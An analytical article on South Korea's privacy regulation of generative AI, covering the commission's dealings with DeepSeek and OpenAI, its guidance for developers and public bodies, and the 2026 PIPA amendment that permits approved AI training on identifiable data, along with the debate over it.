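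In an assessment of privacy policies, foreign generative AI services averaged 28.3 points for the appropriateness of their content, against 44.6 for Korean ones (Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026)). A later check tested how companies responded to people who asked about their data. On 9 September 2026, more than three years after the first recommendations to OpenAI, the commission again recommended improvements to both OpenAI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek had answered Korean users in Chinese. OpenAI's domestic agent had referred callers to an email address where messages went unanswered, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026).

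### Does a foreign app "transfer" its users' data?

When a Korean user types a prompt into DeepSeek, it goes directly to the company's servers in China, without a Korean branch collecting it first. Overseas transfers have their own legal conditions, so it matters whether this counts as one.

In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis argues that the EU's rules on data transfers do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from people in the EU. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers an almost identical example in its guidelines and concludes that the chapter on transfers "does not apply". The company must still have a legal basis, inform users and keep their data secure. Christakis therefore criticises Berlin's data protection commissioner for relying on the transfer rules against DeepSeek.

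The objection is weaker against the Korean findings, which concerned data that DeepSeek passed to other companies. Volcano was a separate recipient, even by DeepSeek's own account. Nam told reporters that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, and that DeepSeek's failing was that it did not inform users or obtain permission. The remedy was therefore narrow. Under its current policy, DeepSeek collects and stores data from users worldwide directly in China, so ending the transfers to Volcano did not keep Koreans' prompts out of China. The correction did little for anyone worried mainly about access by the Chinese state.

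### Negotiation in Seoul, a ban in Rome

Italy's regulator, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. The company answered the next day that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from the Italian stores and was not subject to EU law. Its website still worked in Italy, and on 30 January the Garante banned the company from processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in force a year later.

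By then South Korea had obtained an opt-out from training, a Korean privacy policy, age checks and an end to the prompt transfers. Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's greater cooperation there to the commission's leverage, mechanisms for holding the company accountable, and market incentives. The commission had a record of severe measures. For example, it ordered the destruction of Alipay's model in the same month that DeepSeek launched.

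The comparison does not prove that negotiation works better than blocking. Italy imposed its ban after DeepSeek had denied that EU law applied, so the lack of cooperation came first. Italy had also blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI made changes within weeks to get the service restored. A ban can therefore lead a company to negotiate if it wants the market enough. Berlin tried a softer approach in May 2025, asking DeepSeek to comply or withdraw its apps, without success. When Berlin then asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app, they left it in their stores.

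South Korea's approach produced more visible changes, while Italy's gave stronger formal protection to people whose data DeepSeek might otherwise process. The Korean regulator also relied on DeepSeek's own reports for important facts, including what had happened to the prompts.

### How the Act reaches companies abroad

DeepSeek initially denied that the EU's privacy law applied to it, although the law expressly covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The company cooperated in South Korea, where PIPA has no such clause, so the difference in wording did not determine how it behaved.

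In an April 2024 guideline, the commission set out its test for when the Act applies to foreign companies. According to Chambers, the commission considers whether a company offers goods or services to people in South Korea, whether its activities affect them, and whether it has an establishment in the country. DeepSeek had no Korean office, but it offered its app in Korean stores and processed Korean users' prompts, so the first two factors favoured applying the Act. The guideline is not binding law, and no court tested it in either case because OpenAI and DeepSeek both agreed to work with the commission.

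Another foreign company, the operator of an online wiki, ignored repeated requests for documents, arguing that Korean law did not apply because its headquarters were overseas. In November 2025 the commission referred it to law enforcement. Such a referral is much less of a threat to a company with no staff or assets in South Korea.

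## From checklists to approved use of identifiable data: guidance and the 2026 amendment

After the Lee Luda decision, developers knew that the phrase "new service development" would not cover training a chatbot on private messages, but they did not know what would. The commission has since published a series of guides, starting with a self-checklist in May 2021. In August 2026 the National Assembly gave the commission the power to approve training on identifiable data without people's consent.

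### From a checklist to a guide on scraped data

The self-checklist appeared about a month after the decision. It breaks the Act down into 16 items and 54 questions, which cover a service from planning and data collection to the destruction of data. Developers use it to check, for instance, whether they have a legal basis for the data and whether their consent form states the purpose clearly. Most of the questions restate existing duties, so the checklist probably helped start-ups without a lawyer more than companies with a hard case.

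In August 2023 the commission said it would regulate AI through principles instead of detailed rules, because the technology changes quickly and uses data in complicated ways. According to Shin & Kim, the commission promised criteria for each stage of a project, a team to advise developers and a "prior adequacy review", in which a company can ask the commission to check a planned service.

A guide on publicly available personal information followed on 17 July 2024. It covers personal information that anyone can lawfully access, even if the people concerned did not publish it themselves. Sources include websites, blogs, publications, broadcasts and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The guide excludes private conversations, as Shin & Kim explain, so it does not cover chats like those Scatter Lab used.

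A developer can't ask everyone who appears on the web for consent, so the guide relies on the provision in Article 15 for a controller's legitimate interests. The developer must have a legitimate purpose, need the data for it, and show that its interest clearly outweighs the rights of the people concerned. To help show this, it can choose the safeguards that suit its system, such as checking its sources, deleting identity numbers, removing duplicate passages (which models memorise more easily) and filtering the model's output.

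The AI Privacy Risk Management Model of December 2024 gives developers a method for making that choice. They identify the type of AI and its use, list the privacy risks, estimate how likely and serious each is, and select measures to reduce them. For example, a chatbot may repeat its training data, and a recruitment system may assess applicants using information they never disclosed.

### The generative AI guidelines of August 2025

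The commission gives its fullest advice to developers in its *Guidelines on Personal Data Processing for Generative AI*, which divide a project into four stages: setting the purpose, choosing a strategy, training and developing the model, and applying and managing the system. PIPC (2026) lists the guidelines among its "pro-innovation" policies, which are meant to reduce legal uncertainty.

At the first stage, the developer defines what the AI is for and finds a legal basis for each source of data. For scraped data, the guidelines keep the legitimate-interest test of 2024. For users' prompts and other data that a company already holds, the legal basis depends on how close the training is to the purpose for which the data was collected. If training is part of that purpose, the original basis covers it. If training is reasonably related to it, the company may rely on the Act's rule on additional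 use. If training is a separate purpose, the company needs new consent or another basis, or it must pseudonymise the data and use the research exemption.

The middle category will cause most of the disputes. A translation service that learns from users' corrections to improve its translations has a good argument that the two purposes are related. If the same company used those texts to build a companion chatbot, the argument would be much weaker, and its users would be in a similar position to Scatter Lab's. Many real cases fall in between, such as a general chatbot that uses today's prompts to train its next version. In DeepSeek's case, the commission accepted notice and an opt-out.

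In the second stage, the company obtains its model by sending requests to another company's model, adapting a ready-made one, or building its own. If it sends requests to another company's model, users' prompts leave the company, possibly for another country, so its contract with the provider has to limit what the provider does with them. A company that adapts an existing model takes on whatever that model has memorised, and should check where it came from and install corrected versions. A company that builds its own is responsible for the data from the start.

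The guidelines recommend safeguards at several levels during training. Developers can remove or pseudonymise identifiers in the data, adjust the model so that it refuses to reveal personal details, and filter the finished system's inputs and outputs. Using several layers matters because each sometimes fails. For example, Scatter Lab's filter for its GitHub data missed real names that a second check might have caught.

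Before launch, the developer tests whether the model reveals training data and whether prompts can bypass its restrictions. After launch, the developer keeps monitoring the model and handles people's requests to see or delete their data. If it cannot delete someone's data from the trained model, it can block the data from appearing in the output and explain the limitation.

### Guidance for public bodies, and its legal force

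On 23 July 2026 the commission published guidelines for public institutions, many of which lack both AI and privacy specialists. PIPC (2026) describes ten points for staff to check, spread over design, development and operation, with safeguards that depend on the use:

- For simple assistance, such as summarising documents or answering enquiries, the institution should tell staff which uses it permits and filter inputs and outputs.
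- When AI links databases to analyse cases or recommend something, the institution should check its legal basis for each connection, limit access, and watch for use beyond the original purpose and for excessive inferences about people.
- Before AI helps to select welfare recipients or detect risks, the institution should examine whether it needs the system at all and whether the system works. People must be able to object, ask for an explanation and have the decision reviewed.

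None of these guides is binding. A developer that skips a recommended safeguard does not automatically break the law, although it may have breached a duty in the Act that the safeguard was meant to meet. The guides show how the commission reads the Act, and a company that followed them will find its conduct easier to defend. But a court may read the Act differently, and the commission cannot use a guide to permit something the Act prohibits.

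### Why temporary exemptions were not enough

Voice phishing, in which callers pose as officials, bank staff or relatives to obtain money, shows the problem. A model that detects it has to be trained on recorded calls, and the people recorded did not agree to this. Removing names from a transcript is easy, but the voice itself can identify the speaker, and altering it may destroy the information used to detect fraud. 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야*, lists features of speech, behaviour and surrounding context among the information that pseudonymisation can damage.

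The commission handled such cases through a regulatory sandbox, which exempts approved trials from certain rules. Developers of voice-phishing detection and self-driving robots could use original recordings or video if they protected the data. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) gives two reasons why the commission wanted more than the sandbox. Sandbox approvals last only two to four years, but detection models need retraining as fraudsters change their methods. The commission also thought that exemptions under laws written to promote particular industries did not protect privacy well enough, so it wanted a basis for such data use in the general privacy law.

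### Three conditions for using identifiable data

The National Assembly passed the AI special provisions on 20 August 2026. They combine bills by Min Byung-deok of the Democratic Party and Koh Dong-jin of the People Power Party, the two main parties. The government promulgated the amendment on 8 September as Act No. 21910, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027.

Under Article 28-12, a controller may use personal information that it has lawfully collected to develop AI, or to improve an existing system, beyond the original purpose. BKL's *NATIONAL ASSEMBLY PASSES PIPA AMENDMENT* (2026), a note by a Korean law firm, sets out the conditions:

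1. Developing the technology would be difficult with anonymised or pseudonymised data, given the nature of the information and its relevance to the project.
2. The controller has safeguards that meet standards in the enforcement decree, such as a secure processing environment.
3. The project promotes the public interest, protects the interests of the people concerned or of others, or promotes social benefit. In every case, the risk of unjustifiably harming anyone's interests must be manifestly low.

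A controller almost certainly has to meet all three conditions, although the commission's English press release joins the first condition and the public-interest condition with "or". Read literally, the press release would let a company qualify by showing that pseudonymised data perform badly, whatever the project was for. BKL says that all three conditions are required, and Shin & Kim's summary of the committee's bill uses the Korean words for "satisfy all". 장 reports that officials later tidied some of the wording without changing the substance. The press release is an unofficial translation, and the "or" belongs inside the third condition, between the different kinds of benefit.

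### Approval, supervision and withdrawal

A project that meets the conditions still needs the commission's approval. Shin & Kim call this a "de facto permission regime". The commission can attach conditions to its approval, and it may use a shorter procedure for a technology substantially similar to one it has already approved.

It also decides which of the Act's other rules will not apply to the project. Article 28-15 lists the rules it can waive: the limits on using and sharing data beyond their purpose, the duties to notify people about the source and use of their data, the restrictions on sensitive information and official identity numbers, the rules on cameras, and those on sending data abroad for processing. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee added wording to clarify that approval does not automatically waive all of these. People's rights to see their data, correct them or stop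 their processing are not on the list, so they should still apply, although they do not apply to pseudonymised information.

Projects that involve sensitive information, identity numbers or serious effects on people may need a risk assessment before the commission decides. After approval, the commission must publish the applicant's name, the main points it reviewed and a summary of any assessment. The company must state the purpose and type of use in its privacy policy.

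The commission then checks compliance periodically. It must stop all processing under the approval if:

- the company obtained approval by deception;
- the project no longer meets the legal requirements;
- the company breaks a condition of the approval;
- the company fails to start within six months without good reason; or
- a major change makes the purpose clearly unattainable.

Many details depend on the enforcement decree, which is still a draft and may change. The draft the commission published on 23 November 2026 would require a company to name a person responsible for the data and to destroy the data once it no longer needs them, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026). Segye Ilbo reported the next day that developers of riskier technology would also have to assess the dangers in advance and strictly control access.

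As in the Lee Luda case, destroying the training data would not settle what happens to the model. The same question arises if the commission withdraws approval halfway through. According to BKL's summary, the company must then take "necessary measures," but the summary does not specify whether these include deleting or retraining the model.

### Would a new Lee Luda qualify?

As an illustration, not a prediction of any ruling, suppose that in 2027 a company with Scatter Lab's collection of chats asks to use them, with names and addresses intact, for a companion chatbot.

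| Requirement | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfully collected data | Fails for part of the collection | The company took children's data without a parent's consent, and information about users' sex lives without separate consent |
| Pseudonymised data will not do | Depends on the commission | Masking names and numbers need not spoil the style of a conversation, but no filter finds every identifying detail |
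| Safeguards | Fails as Scatter Lab worked; a new project could pass | Scatter Lab published messages on GitHub; a successor could keep them in a closed system with access logs |
| Public or social benefit | Depends on the commission | The company might cite relief from loneliness, while critics would call the product entertainment |
| Manifestly low risk | Fails for the reply database; depends for training | The database would show strangers the original private sentences, whereas a trained model might repeat only a few |

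A further problem is that the provisions cover only AI development, while the reply database was part of a running service. The same problem arose under the research exemption. BKL also warns that giving data to third parties needs separate analysis.

The chat partners are the hardest part of the example. They never agreed to anything, so the commission would first have to decide whether the company had lawfully collected their half of each conversation. If the collection was lawful, the new provisions could allow training on messages from people who have never heard of the company. Otherwise, most two-person chats would be unusable, however careful the developer was.

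The first and third conditions are also hard to meet together. The more the company insists that it needs identifying details, the harder it becomes to show that the risk is manifestly low. A company working on fraud detection can argue that voices are essential and that few people will ever have access to the recordings, but this argument is weaker for a chatbot that talks to the public.

### Who should decide?

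Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the commission, argues that consent often protects people less than it appears to. Song said at the new chair's first news conference that requiring consent for everything spreads formal procedures and makes consent less effective, Hwang reported in Digital Today. Song believes that original data improve a model's performance and that companies can use them safely under stronger safeguards. Song's examples were autonomous driving and voice phishing, which are among the easiest to defend.

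Supporters also point to legal certainty. BKL expects the commission's decisions to give developers some predictability, since they would no longer have to guess whether a court will accept their reading of "reasonably related". *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025) likewise identifies an urgent need for a framework that protects personal data without hindering innovation. For now the certainty is limited, because nobody knows how the commission will apply the benefit test.

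Jang Yeo-kyung, director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a Korean civil society group, objects to the principle of letting the commission approve the use of identifiable data without consent. In an interview in Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2. Just Digital Transition)* (2026), two months before the vote, Jang said this could be seen as "a dismantling of core principles". Jang cites as a precedent an airport screening project run by the Ministry of Justice. Contractors trained systems on about 170 million immigration records, including facial images, before public criticism stopped the work. The state would not confirm whose data they had used, so complainants struggled to show that the project had affected them. The Constitutional Court dismissed their case in 2026 because the project had ended. A report by the digital rights group Jinbonet,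 APC (2025), lists the project alongside Lee Luda among civil society's main concerns about AI.

The amendment partly addresses this complaint, because the public would learn who had applied and for what purpose. But individuals would not learn through it whether their own records were in the training data, and the commission may waive the duties under which they might have been notified personally.

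In January 2026 the People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the lawyers' group Minbyun, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions and others criticised the draft national AI action plan in a joint notice. They accused the government of treating it as settled that a few AI companies could use citizens' personal information in its original form. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage*, reported that civic groups were still trying to stop the bill a week before the vote.

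The benefit test gives them grounds for concern. BKL advises applicants to describe the social value of their projects, such as better accessibility, safer services or lower social costs. Almost any company could claim one of these. The requirement that risk be manifestly low is stricter, but the commission judges that too.

Kyoungsic Min criticises this reliance on the commission in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, arguing that the amendment moves the decision from accountable companies to the regulator and asking, "Who supervises the supervisor?" The commission will approve projects, choose which protections to suspend and later check its own approvals. If it finds that a project has harmed people, it may also have to admit that it misjudged the risk. Published decisions would let outsiders criticise its reasoning, provided the summaries are detailed enough and do not leave out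 the difficult parts as trade secrets.

The commission held an online discussion ahead of its wider reform of consent, due in December 2026. Of the 1,333 participants, 88% said they had seen repeated consent become a formality, and 94% thought clear notice and a right to refuse at any time mattered more than prior consent (최, 2026, *개보위, 개인정보 '반복 동의' 완화하는 법 개정 검토⋯"12월 혁신 방안 발표"*). The participants chose to take part, so they may not represent the public, and their answers support an easy way to refuse as much as less consent. The AI special provisions do not add an easy way to refuse, so people have only the Act's general right to ask a company to stop processing their data. The commission says its reform will keep separate consent for sensitive information such as health and biometric data, but from March 2027 it will be able to waive that requirement for approved AI projects.
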